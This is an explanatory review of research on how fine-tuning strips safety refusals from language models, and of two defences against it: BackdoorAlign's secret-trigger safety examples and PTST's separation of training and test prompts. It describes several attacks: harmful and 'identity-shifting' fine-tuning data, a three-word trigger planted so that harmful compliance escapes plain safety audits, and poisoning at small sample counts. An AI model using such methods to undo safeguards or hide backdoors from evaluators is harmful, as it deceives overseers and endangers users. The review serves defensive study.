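# Secret triggers and system-prompt separation as defences for fine-tuned language models

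## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and how the damage is measured

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can undo much of this training. It is also a common commercial service, in which a customer uploads examples of a task and the provider trains a copy of its model on them for the customer to use.

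Two defences from February 2024 work through the system prompt, the text that a provider or developer places before a conversation to set how the model should behave. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes BackdoorAlign, which ties refusals to a secret string in the system prompt. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST), which leaves the safety prompt (a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests) out of training and adds it once the model is in use.

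### Safety training, fine-tuning and templates

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pre-training on a large body of text teaches the model to predict the next token, but does not specifically teach it to refuse requests. It learns to refuse in a later stage called safety training. Developers show the model requests with suitable answers, then adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of its answers supply the reward. RLHF is expensive, and providers do not repeat it after a customer fine-tunes the model. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) point out in *SafeTuneBed* that providers implicitly assume the refusals will survive fine-tuning.

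The customer's run is normally supervised fine-tuning. Each training example has a system prompt *s*, a user input *u* and the answer *a* that the model should learn to give. For *m* examples, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

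Here θ stands for the weights of the safety-trained model and Δθ for the change from fine-tuning. The probability that the changed model gives the wanted answer after reading the system prompt and the user input is *p*. The sum falls as the wanted answers become more likely. Many fine-tuning runs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added weights.

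The sum has no term for the old refusals. If all the examples concern arithmetic, a change that makes the right answers more likely lowers the loss, however it affects the model's answers about malware. The probability is also conditional on the system prompt, so the model learns each answer with a particular prompt present and may behave differently without it. Both of the 2024 defences exploit this.

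The system prompt is one part of a prompt template, the fixed text and markers that software wraps around a user's request before the model reads it. Take the question "How many minutes are there in three hours?" Under the minimal chat template for Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, the model reads:

> *(marker that opens the instruction)* How many minutes are there in three hours? *(marker that closes it)*

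Under the template with Meta's recommended safety prompt, it reads:

> *(marker that opens the instruction)* *(marker that opens the system prompt)* You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. *(several more sentences about safety)* *(marker that closes the system prompt)* How many minutes are there in three hours? *(marker that closes the instruction)*

The template around a user's message can change even when the message stays the same. The training template is the one used during fine-tuning, and the test template is the one used during use or evaluation. Developers usually keep the two identical because a mismatch can hurt performance on the task.

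### How little it takes

Qi and colleagues measured the damage on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta. Both were current in 2023 and are far behind today's models. They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (refuses) to 5 (fully complies). The table shows the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

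| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

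The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates on Llama 2. OpenAI's screening of uploaded data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. The identity-shifting examples contain nothing harmful to flag. They teach the model to identify as an "absolutely obedient agent" and to open each answer with a promise to comply.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate varies between 0% and 5.5% because the experiments used different system prompts. Within each experiment, Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt for training and testing, so that any change in the rate would come from fine-tuning. They therefore did not test what happens when the training and testing prompts differ.

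The rows for Alpaca and Dolly are more surprising, since nobody there is trying to attack the model. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with refusing. In a later experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmful answers rose far less than when it was fine-tuned on the datasets' original answers. The rise therefore seems to come mainly from the newness of the content or format, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

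The 2023 figures for fine-tuning on harmless data may not carry over well to current commercial services. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's interface in 2025, harmful answers became rarer, which they attributed to guardrails inside the service. Deliberate attacks can still succeed, however. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes attacks by Murphy and colleagues on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They added jailbreak prompts, which are wordings designed to get past refusals, to harmful training examples. A very small proportion of these examples in otherwise benign data brought nearly every model close to the maximum harmfulness score.

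### Two threat models

The last two rows of the table describe a different problem from the first three, and a defence against one might not work against the other.

BackdoorAlign assumes a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service, who can only upload training data and later query the resulting model. The provider trains and hosts the model, so it can add examples to the data and put text in front of every query. This is harmful fine-tuning in the strict sense, where the data contains harmful requests with compliant answers. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent defence for the same setting, assumes that some fraction of the upload is harmful and that the provider cannot tell which part.

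PTST assumes a well-meaning owner who fine-tunes a model on harmless data, such as grade-school math problems, and puts it online with a fixed test template. The attacker is a member of the public who can't see the weights or the training data and can only type a harmful request into the template.

In both settings, someone trustworthy controls the system prompt. Qi and colleagues also consider an attacker who downloads open weights and fine-tunes them privately. This attacker also controls the system prompt, so a defence that depends on its contents is useless.

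### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest defence is to add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to the fine-tuning data. Bianchi and colleagues did this in 2023 with Llama 1, which had no prior safety training, and Qi and colleagues report that this made the model safer. Later papers, including *Antibody* (2026), call the method SafeInstr.

Qi and colleagues mixed Bianchi's safety data into their own fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 100 harmful examples, adding 10 safety examples lowered the share of test answers scored 5, meaning full compliance, from 91.8% to 72.1%. Adding 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and adding 100, or one refusal for every harmful example, still left it at 23.0%. With Alpaca, the gain was smaller and soon stopped growing: 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 left it at 22.1%. None of these mixtures returned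 the model to its rate before fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues mixed just 11 ordinary safety examples with 100 harmful ones, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase. The share of answers counted as harmful fell from 94.9% to 34.9% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 75.6% to 60.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Plain mixing needs many safety examples, probably partly because of the loss function. A safety example and a harmful example present the same kind of request, often under the same system prompt, but demand opposite answers. The input doesn't indicate which to follow, so the answer the model learns depends on how many examples there are of each. People can also phrase a harmful request in so many ways that a modest set of refusals will miss most of them. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that blend mathematics problems with harmful questions. Llama 2 refused almost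 all of them before fine-tuning on mathematics but answered many afterwards, even with safety examples in the data.

An attacker can also use safety examples to hide the damage from fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues added three arbitrary words to the end of each of their 100 harmful requests and mixed in 100 ordinary safety examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on this mix complied fully with only 4.2% of the plain test requests, but with 63.3% when the three words followed them. The words had become a trigger, an input pattern that training has tied to a particular behaviour, and a safety audit with plain requests would have missed it. In BackdoorAlign, the provider uses the same mechanism to train a trigger for refusing.

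### Before, during or after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Some harden the model before customers fine-tune it. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that refusals can withstand later shifts. Others change the fine-tuning run itself. Besides SafeInstr, these include Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and training on the customer's task. A third group repairs the model after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA, for example, projects the LoRA update back towards the direction of the original safety training.

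Hardening the model before fine-tuning only has to be done once, and, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes, the provider need not see the customer's data. But the provider must guess what harmful data will look like. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) tested such defences on Llama 3 8B with customers' harmful data that differed from the provider's, and they did substantially worse than the paper's own later-stage method on both safety and task accuracy. A defence applied during fine-tuning acts while the harmful data is changing the model, but it adds work to every run. Repair after fine-tuning has to deal with whatever damage the run has done. In Li and colleagues' experiments, defences from one phase rarely held against attacks from another.

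Li and colleagues classify BackdoorAlign and PTST as defences applied before fine-tuning, treating them as preparation of data and templates. They seem to fit more naturally in the fine-tuning stage, because BackdoorAlign adds safety examples to the customer's own training run and PTST determines which template the run uses. Liu and colleagues place Bianchi's mixing method in that stage for the same reason. BackdoorAlign and PTST do, however, also each need a particular system prompt when the model is used.

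### Counting harmful answers

Most of these studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers, but they differ a good deal in what they count as an answer.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This test takes little compute, but it mistakes some harmful answers for refusals and some harmless answers for successful attacks. Their list includes the word "illegal", so an answer that gives full instructions and then remarks that all this is illegal counts as a refusal. Qi and colleagues found answers of this kind. They also found the opposite mistake. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, a fine-tuned model wrote one that concluded there was no link, and the keyword test marked it as harmful.

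Lyu and colleagues use a GPT-4 judge with the scale from 1 to 5, and count only a 5 as success. On Qi and colleagues' version of that scale, an answer with explicitly prohibited content that does not quite deliver what the user wanted gets a 4, so an attack success rate that counts only 5s would leave it out.

The third method uses a moderation classifier, a smaller model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues report the percentage of answers that such a classifier labels unsafe, which they call the "harmful score". This measure is unrelated to the 1-to-5 score.

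Qi and colleagues ran five judges over the same outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figures are the percentage of answers that each judge flagged.

| Judge | Before → after 100 harmful examples | Before → after one epoch of Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, score of 5 | 1.8 → 91.8 | 5.5 → 31.8 |
| Refusal keywords | 4.6 → 90.9 | 11.2 → 44.6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0 → 10.3 | 0 → 1.8 |
| Detoxify | 0 → 2.7 | 0 → 0.6 |
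| Perspective | 0 → 1.8 | 0 → 0.3 |

The bottom three tools look mainly for toxic or explicit language, which a politely worded guide to fraud does not contain. Liu and colleagues used a different classifier, so these low figures do not apply to it. GPT-4 and the keywords give similar scores for the heavily attacked model, but their scores differ by almost 13 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Two models with an ASR of 20% may therefore behave very differently if different judges scored them.

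Results can differ even when studies use the same type of judge. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, again for five epochs, and got a keyword ASR of 75.6%, while Qi and colleagues got 90.9%. The average GPT-4 scores were nearly identical, at 4.86 and 4.82. The keyword lists differed, and Wang and colleagues used only 275 of the 330 test questions. Differences in training data make comparison even harder. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 recent defences and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used.

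The measured damage also depends partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). They saved 150 versions in all and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on the original datasets made the models more harmful every time, so the basic finding is solid, but the size of the effect is less certain. In the widest case, two Llama models that differed only in their seed answered 73% and 82% of the requests. Retesting the same model also changed its score when it generated text with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, and the fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals.

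A jump from 2% to 89% is far too large for a random seed to explain, but the gaps between competing defences are often much smaller. Liu and colleagues, for instance, report that Surgery improves on earlier methods by 5.90%, 11.25% and 9.55% on three benchmarks. They used different models and a different judge from Fraser and colleagues, so the nine-point spread does not apply directly. Still, with margins this small, it would be better to have several training runs for each number before ranking the methods.

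## BackdoorAlign: safety examples tied to a secret prompt

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a model through its training data. The attacker adds a small number of poisoned examples that pair a trigger with that behaviour. After training, the model acts normally unless the trigger appears, in which case it shows the planted behaviour.

*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. Later attacks on language models used words, sentence structures or writing styles as triggers. The three arbitrary words that Qi and colleagues added to harmful requests were one such trigger.

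The same mechanism can also protect a model. For example, an owner can train a model to give a fixed signature in response to a secret phrase, and later use the phrase to prove that someone else's model is a copy. BackdoorAlign trains the model to respond with refusal instead of a signature.

### How the method works

Wang and colleagues start from the observation that backdoor attacks need very little data. Poisoning about 1% of a training set can be enough to control what the model does whenever the trigger appears. A provider with a handful of safety examples is in a similar position, since the customer may upload far more data that pulls the other way. The method has five steps:

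1. The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens. It looks like a jumble of word fragments from several languages.
2. The provider prepares 11 safety examples. Wang and colleagues took one harmful question from each of the 11 categories in Qi and colleagues' test set and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals.
3. The provider puts the secret prompt in front of the system prompt in these 11 examples, and leaves the customer's examples as they are.
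4. The provider fine-tunes the model on both sets together.
5. Once the model is in use, the provider puts the secret prompt in front of the system prompt for every request. It does not have to judge which requests are harmful.

One safety example opens with the random tokens, followed by the same system prompt as the harmful training data. That prompt tells the model to be helpful and always execute the user's instructions. The user then asks for a nasty insult, and the model apologises and declines.

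The loss adds a sum over the safety examples to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Let *t* be the secret prompt, *m* the number of customer examples and *k* the number of safety examples. The sign ‖ joins two pieces of text.

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\right)}_{\text{customer's data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{m+k} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [t \,\Vert\, s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\right)}_{\text{safety examples}}$$

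Without *t*, this is the loss for plain mixing, in which harmful and safety examples train the model towards opposite behaviours. Because *t* appears only in the safety examples, the model can lower both sums at once by refusing harmful requests when the string is present and answering them when it is absent.

This is why Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's own data could strengthen the link between the trigger and refusal. Each harmful example without the trigger is further evidence that the trigger, rather than the request, predicts a refusal. However, they did not test this effect separately, and harmful examples also make the model more likely to comply in general. The link also formed when the customer's data was entirely harmless, so it does not depend on harmful examples.

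*BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024 version) explains why the model should not start refusing everything, even though the string accompanies every request. Before fine-tuning, the model already refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Tying the string to refusals of harmful requests takes few examples because it reinforces existing behaviour. Refusing harmless requests would be new behaviour, and 11 examples that contain no harmless requests are too few to teach it.

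### Why a few examples may be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support for using so little data. Earlier work on pre-training had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned examples a backdoor attack needs as the training set grows. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and poisoned the data to make them produce gibberish in response to a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

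They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the situation in BackdoorAlign. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. At all three dataset sizes they tried (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000), the backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time.

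For the German trigger, they fitted a formula to the success rate, with *n* for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Under this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger (100,000 examples instead of 1,000) needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their data about as well, so this one is best treated as a rough description of the range they tested.

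If the same holds for refusals, a provider would not need to add safety examples in proportion to the customer's data. That would answer a common objection to plain mixing, which is that the more data a customer uploads, the more safety data the provider has to add and the more computation it needs. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, attributes this objection to the paper on Lisa.

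Eleven is still well below 50 to 90, and there are at least two possible reasons why Wang and colleagues needed fewer examples. Their GPT-3.5 Turbo run went through the data five times, while Souly and colleagues showed the model each example only once in the German experiment. Wang and colleagues' model could also already refuse harmful requests, whereas the attacks in Souly and colleagues' study taught a model to act against its earlier training. Even with a near-constant requirement, 11 examples may not always be enough.

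### The main test

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models from 2023 on Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples, then asked them 275 harmful questions. "Plain safety examples" in the table means the same 11 questions and refusals without the secret prompt. ASR again depends on refusal phrases, and the harm score is GPT-4's average rating on the 1-to-5 scale. ARC-Challenge tests school science, and MT-Bench scores open-ended answers out of 10.

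| Model and defence | ASR (%) | Harm score | ARC-Challenge (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, before the attack | 3.27 | 1.11 | 51.19 | 7.16 |
| No defence | 94.91 | 4.68 | 51.11 | 6.02 |
| Plain safety examples | 34.91 | 2.49 | 50.68 | 6.32 |
| BackdoorAlign | 3.64 | 1.22 | 51.88 | 6.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, before the attack | 5.45 | 1.25 | 82.49 | 8.56 |
| No defence | 75.64 | 4.86 | 69.77 | 8.38 |
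| Plain safety examples | 60.00 | 4.55 | 70.88 | 8.22 |
| BackdoorAlign | 14.91 | 1.73 | 69.17 | 8.46 |

On Llama 2, the defended model failed to refuse 10 of the 275 questions, compared with 9 for the original model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the defence recovered much of the original model's safety, but not all of it, with 41 failures compared with 15 for the original. The harm scores follow the same pattern, so the improvement is not just due to refusal phrases appearing in harmful answers.

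The attack lowered some of the general scores, most visibly on ARC-Challenge for GPT-3.5 Turbo. BackdoorAlign did not undo that loss or add much to it. None of these benchmarks is designed to test whether a model has become too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so that side effect could have gone unnoticed.

The NeurIPS version also tests how many plain safety examples are needed to match BackdoorAlign on Llama 2. With 100, the ASR was still 33.09%, hardly better than with 11. It fell to 9.82% with 200 and 4.73% with 300, so the secret prompt replaced nearly 290 examples. Adding 11 examples took little extra computing time, lengthening a pass through the training data from 16.40 to 18.77 seconds on one graphics processor.

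BackdoorAlign also worked with LoRA. The ASR on Llama 2 was 95.27% with no defence, 40.36% with plain safety examples and 2.91% with the secret prompt. Against the identity-shifting attack, which uses no harmful examples, BackdoorAlign lowered the ASR from 89.45% to 0.36% on Llama 2 and from 48.72% to 4.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Wang and colleagues give no error bars, because repeated fine-tuning would have cost too much. The gap between 34.91% and 3.64% is too wide to attribute to chance in training, but some of the smaller differences in their follow-up experiments may be due to chance.

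### What the trigger contributes

The random tokens alone could have caused the improvement, if a strange string at the start of the prompt made the model less likely to answer. Wang and colleagues checked this on Llama 2 by testing the models with and without the string. The table shows the ASR for each combination.

| How the provider trained the model | String present in use | String absent in use |
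|---|---|---|
| 11 plain safety examples | 33.09% | 34.91% |
| 11 safety examples with the string | 3.64% | 26.18% |

In the model trained without the string, adding it changed the ASR by only 1.82 points, or five questions out of 275, so the tokens have almost no effect of their own. Removing the string raised the ASR from 3.64% to 26.18% in the model trained with it. The training had therefore linked the string to refusing, as the method intends.

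Without the string, the model still refused most of the questions, with a compliance rate of 26.18% against 94.91% for the undefended model. If the refusals had depended entirely on the string, the two rates should have been about the same. The 11 refusals evidently taught the model something that carried over to prompts without the string, and this accounts for most of the fall from 94.91%. Adding the string lowered the rate by another 22.54 points.

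This gives a provider an idea of what would happen if the string went missing, for example through a software error. On this test, the model would be roughly as safe as one with plain safety examples, and far less safe than the original.

### Choosing the string and the safety examples

Wang and colleagues tried secret prompts of 10, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens, with five random strings of each length. The average ASR fell as the strings got longer and levelled off at about 150 tokens. Since the model has to process the string with every request, they saw no reason to make it longer than that.

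They also replaced the random tokens with readable text. Llama 2's default safety prompt gave an ASR of 7.64%, and a prompt of about 150 tokens that GPT-4 wrote gave 7.27%, compared with 3.64% for random tokens. They suggest that the model can easily recognise a random string as a trigger because it is so unlike normal text. The difference is 10 or 11 questions, and the readable prompts had no repeated runs, so this evidence is fairly weak.

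Secrecy is a better reason to use random tokens. A customer might guess a common sentence such as "You are a helpful assistant" and then upload training data designed to break its link with refusals, but nobody is going to guess 150 random tokens. Li, Zhao and colleagues, who consider triggers for beneficial uses, generally prefer readable ones, such as a tag that indicates a safety mode, because people can inspect and audit them. Readable triggers would suit an owner who trusts everyone involved in the training, but BackdoorAlign assumes that the customer may be hostile.

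The choice of safety examples made a larger difference. With one question from each harmful category, the ASR on Llama 2 was 3.64%. With 11 questions drawn at random from the same pool, it was 7.64%. When Wang and colleagues had a jailbroken Llama 2 write the questions, one per category, it rose to 20.73%.

The questions in the pool came from the same benchmark as the 275 test questions, although the two sets did not overlap. The best result therefore assumes that a provider's safety examples closely resemble the requests it will later face. A real provider would have to guess those requests, so 20.73% may better indicate how the method performs when the match is less close. This is still lower than the 34.91% for plain examples from the benchmark.

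### Harmful examples hidden in a real task

A customer who uploads only harmful examples is easy to suspect, so Wang and colleagues also mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of a useful task, either summarising dialogues or turning questions into SQL database queries. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's output overlaps with the correct answer. All the results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

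| Fine-tuning data and defence | Dialogue: task score | Dialogue: ASR (%) | SQL: task score | SQL: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.26 | 3.27 | 0.16 | 3.27 |
| Task only | 0.48 | 6.55 | 0.95 | 8.73 |
| Task only, BackdoorAlign | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Task and harmful, no defence | 0.48 | 72.00 | 0.95 | 55.64 |
| Task and harmful, plain safety examples | 0.47 | 22.55 | 0.92 | 14.55 |
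| Task and harmful, BackdoorAlign | 0.46 | 10.55 | 0.91 | 6.91 |

The attack did not lower the task score, so a customer could get a model that does its job well and also answers harmful requests. BackdoorAlign beat plain safety examples by 12 points on one task and 8 on the other, compared with 31 points in the main test on the same model. It lowered the task score by 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as mixing in plain safety examples did.

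When fine-tuned on harmless data, the defended models failed to refuse only 2 of the 275 questions, fewer than the original Llama 2. As long as the secret prompt stays in place, an honest customer may therefore get a safer model than the one they started with.

### Tests by other researchers

At least two other groups have compared BackdoorAlign, which they call BEA (for Backdoor Enhanced Alignment), with plain safety examples, and their results disagree. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, used it as a baseline for their own method. Like Wang and colleagues, they counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, gave the Llama-2-7B base model their own safety training and used a moderation classifier to count harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers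 under each group's own rule.

| Test | No defence | Plain safety examples | BackdoorAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu: Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 95.76 | 1.21 | 7.58 |
| Hsu: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 harmful examples | 94.85 | 3.64 | 10.91 |
| Hsu: Llama-2-7B-Chat, dialogue task and 100 harmful examples | 45.45 | 10.30 | 14.55 |
| Hsu: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 86.67 | 80.00 | 83.33 |
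| Hsiung: Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful examples | 64.00 | 44.33 | 27.33 |
| Hsiung: Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 32.33 | 21.67 | 3.67 |
| Hsiung: Llama-2-7B, dialogue task | 29.67 | 2.67 | 2.00 |

Both groups found that BackdoorAlign greatly reduces the damage from 100 harmful examples. But Hsu and colleagues found that plain safety examples did better in all four tests, whereas Wang and colleagues found that triggered ones did better. One likely reason is that Hsu and colleagues took the plain examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and the triggered ones from Wang and colleagues' release, so their comparison changes the examples as well as the trigger. Wang and colleagues used identical questions and refusals with and without the trigger, which is a better test of the trigger itself. Hsu and colleagues' results do suggest that good ordinary refusals can sometimes work very well, even in small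 numbers.

The two Alpaca results give some indication of how many triggered examples are enough. Hsu and colleagues added only about ten to some 50,000 Alpaca records, and the defence barely helped. The average harm score assigned by GPT-4 was slightly worse with it (2.56) than without it (2.25). Hsiung and colleagues added about 520 to 52,000 records, or 1%, and harmful answers fell from 32.33% to 3.67%. In the same test, plain safety examples reduced harmful answers only to 21.67%, even though they made up 3% of the data.

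These experiments differ in too many ways to establish a threshold, but they fit Souly and colleagues' account reasonably well if a dataset of this size requires somewhere in the tens or low hundreds of examples. Ten would then be too few and 520 more than enough. A provider using the method on large uploads should probably not rely on 11 safety examples.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the link is easy to learn because the model already knows how to refuse. Hsiung and colleagues' results provide a test of this, because they also applied the defence to a version of Llama 2 with no safety training. When the customer's data was 100 harmful examples, prior safety training made little difference. The rate of harmful answers was 24.67% without it and 27.33% with it. Prior safety training made a large difference when the data was harmless, lowering the rate from 26.00% to 3.67% for Alpaca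 and from 26.33% to 2.00% for the dialogue task. The results for harmless data therefore fit this explanation well. Against a direct attack, the model seems to learn most of what it needs from the triggered examples.

### Control, secrecy and later training

BackdoorAlign works only for a provider who controls both the fine-tuning run and every later use of the model. A customer who trains with one company and hosts the model elsewhere can leave out the secret string. Even on the provider's own service, the string is only part of the prompt template, and a later section describes how well the method worked when the rest of the template was absent from safety training.

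The string also has to stay secret. System prompts can leak, as a later section explains, and using 150 random tokens offers no protection once the string is public. Knowing the string would mainly help an attacker who can still influence training, since sending it with a harmful request only makes a refusal more likely. A leak would therefore do the most damage if a provider used the same string for all its customers. Generating a new string for each training run would take almost no effort, and Wang and colleagues' tests with several random strings suggest that the method does not depend on a particular one.

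Customers can still defeat BackdoorAlign by uploading poisoned data, even if the prompt is secret. Li, Wang and Li (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, report that such data succeeded against it in over 90% of cases in five of six tests on small open models.

Later training may also weaken the link between the secret prompt and refusing. Souly and colleagues planted a harmful backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it had almost stopped working after fine-tuning on a further 100,000 harmless examples. Examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour weakened it much faster. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German after a trigger, 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The examples did not have to contain the trigger.

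In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues also conclude that simple safety retraining can remove backdoors attackers plant through fine-tuning. They cite an explanation by Cao and colleagues, who looked at activity inside the model. When the trigger is short, the harmful request still dominates the middle layers, so retraining on such requests overwrites the path the backdoor uses. BackdoorAlign's secret prompt is much longer than a few words, which may make its backdoor harder to remove, but this is a guess.

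Some evidence suggests that backdoors can last. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Li, Zhao and colleagues also report that beneficial backdoors in four open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, can resist tampering. This makes it hard to say how quickly the link in BackdoorAlign would fade, especially in a model much larger than Llama 2 7B.

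Fading deprives an attacker of the planted behaviour, but it also threatens a provider who relies on the backdoor for safety. A customer's second round of fine-tuning could gradually undo the protection added in the first, even if the customer has no bad intentions. Wang and colleagues tested only one round. The obvious precaution is to add triggered safety examples to every new run and shuffle them in with the customer's data. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors worked best when the poisoned examples were spread through the run, and mostly failed when they all came at the beginning.

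## Pure Tuning, Safe Testing: a safety prompt kept out of training

Unlike BackdoorAlign, PTST needs no safety examples in the training data. It changes only the text around the user's request. The owner fine-tunes the model without a safety prompt, then adds one whenever people use the model. "Separation" here means using one system prompt in training and a different one in use. Security researchers also use the term for keeping the system prompt apart from the user's text within a single input, which the next section covers.

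The rule goes against the usual advice to match the training and test templates. Developers still follow that advice. For example, *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic data, applies each model's official chat template in training, validation and use. Lyu and colleagues asked whether a deliberate mismatch could preserve the model's refusals without hurting its task performance too much.

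Meta had done something similar when making Llama 2-Chat. At one stage it had the model write safe answers with a safety prompt in place, then trained the model on those answers without the prompt. Meta's published evaluations used a safety prompt again. Nobody had studied in detail what this mismatch does when an owner fine-tunes the finished model for a new task.

PTST protects a model only if its owner means well and enforces the test template. Lyu and colleagues designed it for harmless training data, and a later section covers other researchers' tests of it on poisoned data.

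### Five templates and a new set of harmful requests

The main experiment uses five templates for Llama 2. The first column gives descriptive names, and the second gives the labels in the paper.

| Template | Label | Text around the request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | text:vanilla | "Question:" before the request, "Answer:" after it |
| Alpaca text | text:alpaca | A sentence announcing an instruction, then headings for the instruction and the response |
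| Minimal chat | chat:vanilla | Llama 2's instruction markers around "Question:" and the request |
| Alpaca chat | chat:alpaca | The Alpaca wording inside Llama 2's instruction markers |
| Safety chat | chat:llama | Minimal chat with Meta's safety prompt before the request |

Only safety chat contains a safety prompt. An owner following PTST trains with one of the other four templates and deploys the model with safety chat. The training template may have a system prompt, as Alpaca chat does, as long as that prompt has no safety message.

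Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths problems. They wanted tasks on which fine-tuning improves the model, because otherwise an owner would have no reason to fine-tune it. Alpaca did not qualify because training the same model on it cut the model's win rate on an instruction-following benchmark from 82.92% to about 26%.

The researchers first measured safety with AdvBench, an existing set of 520 direct harmful instructions, but it missed much of the damage. So they built DirectHarm4, which has 100 requests in each of four categories: malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. GPT-4 generated most of the requests, and they reviewed them by hand. After fine-tuning and testing in minimal chat, the model answered 0.26% of AdvBench but 11.00% of DirectHarm4.

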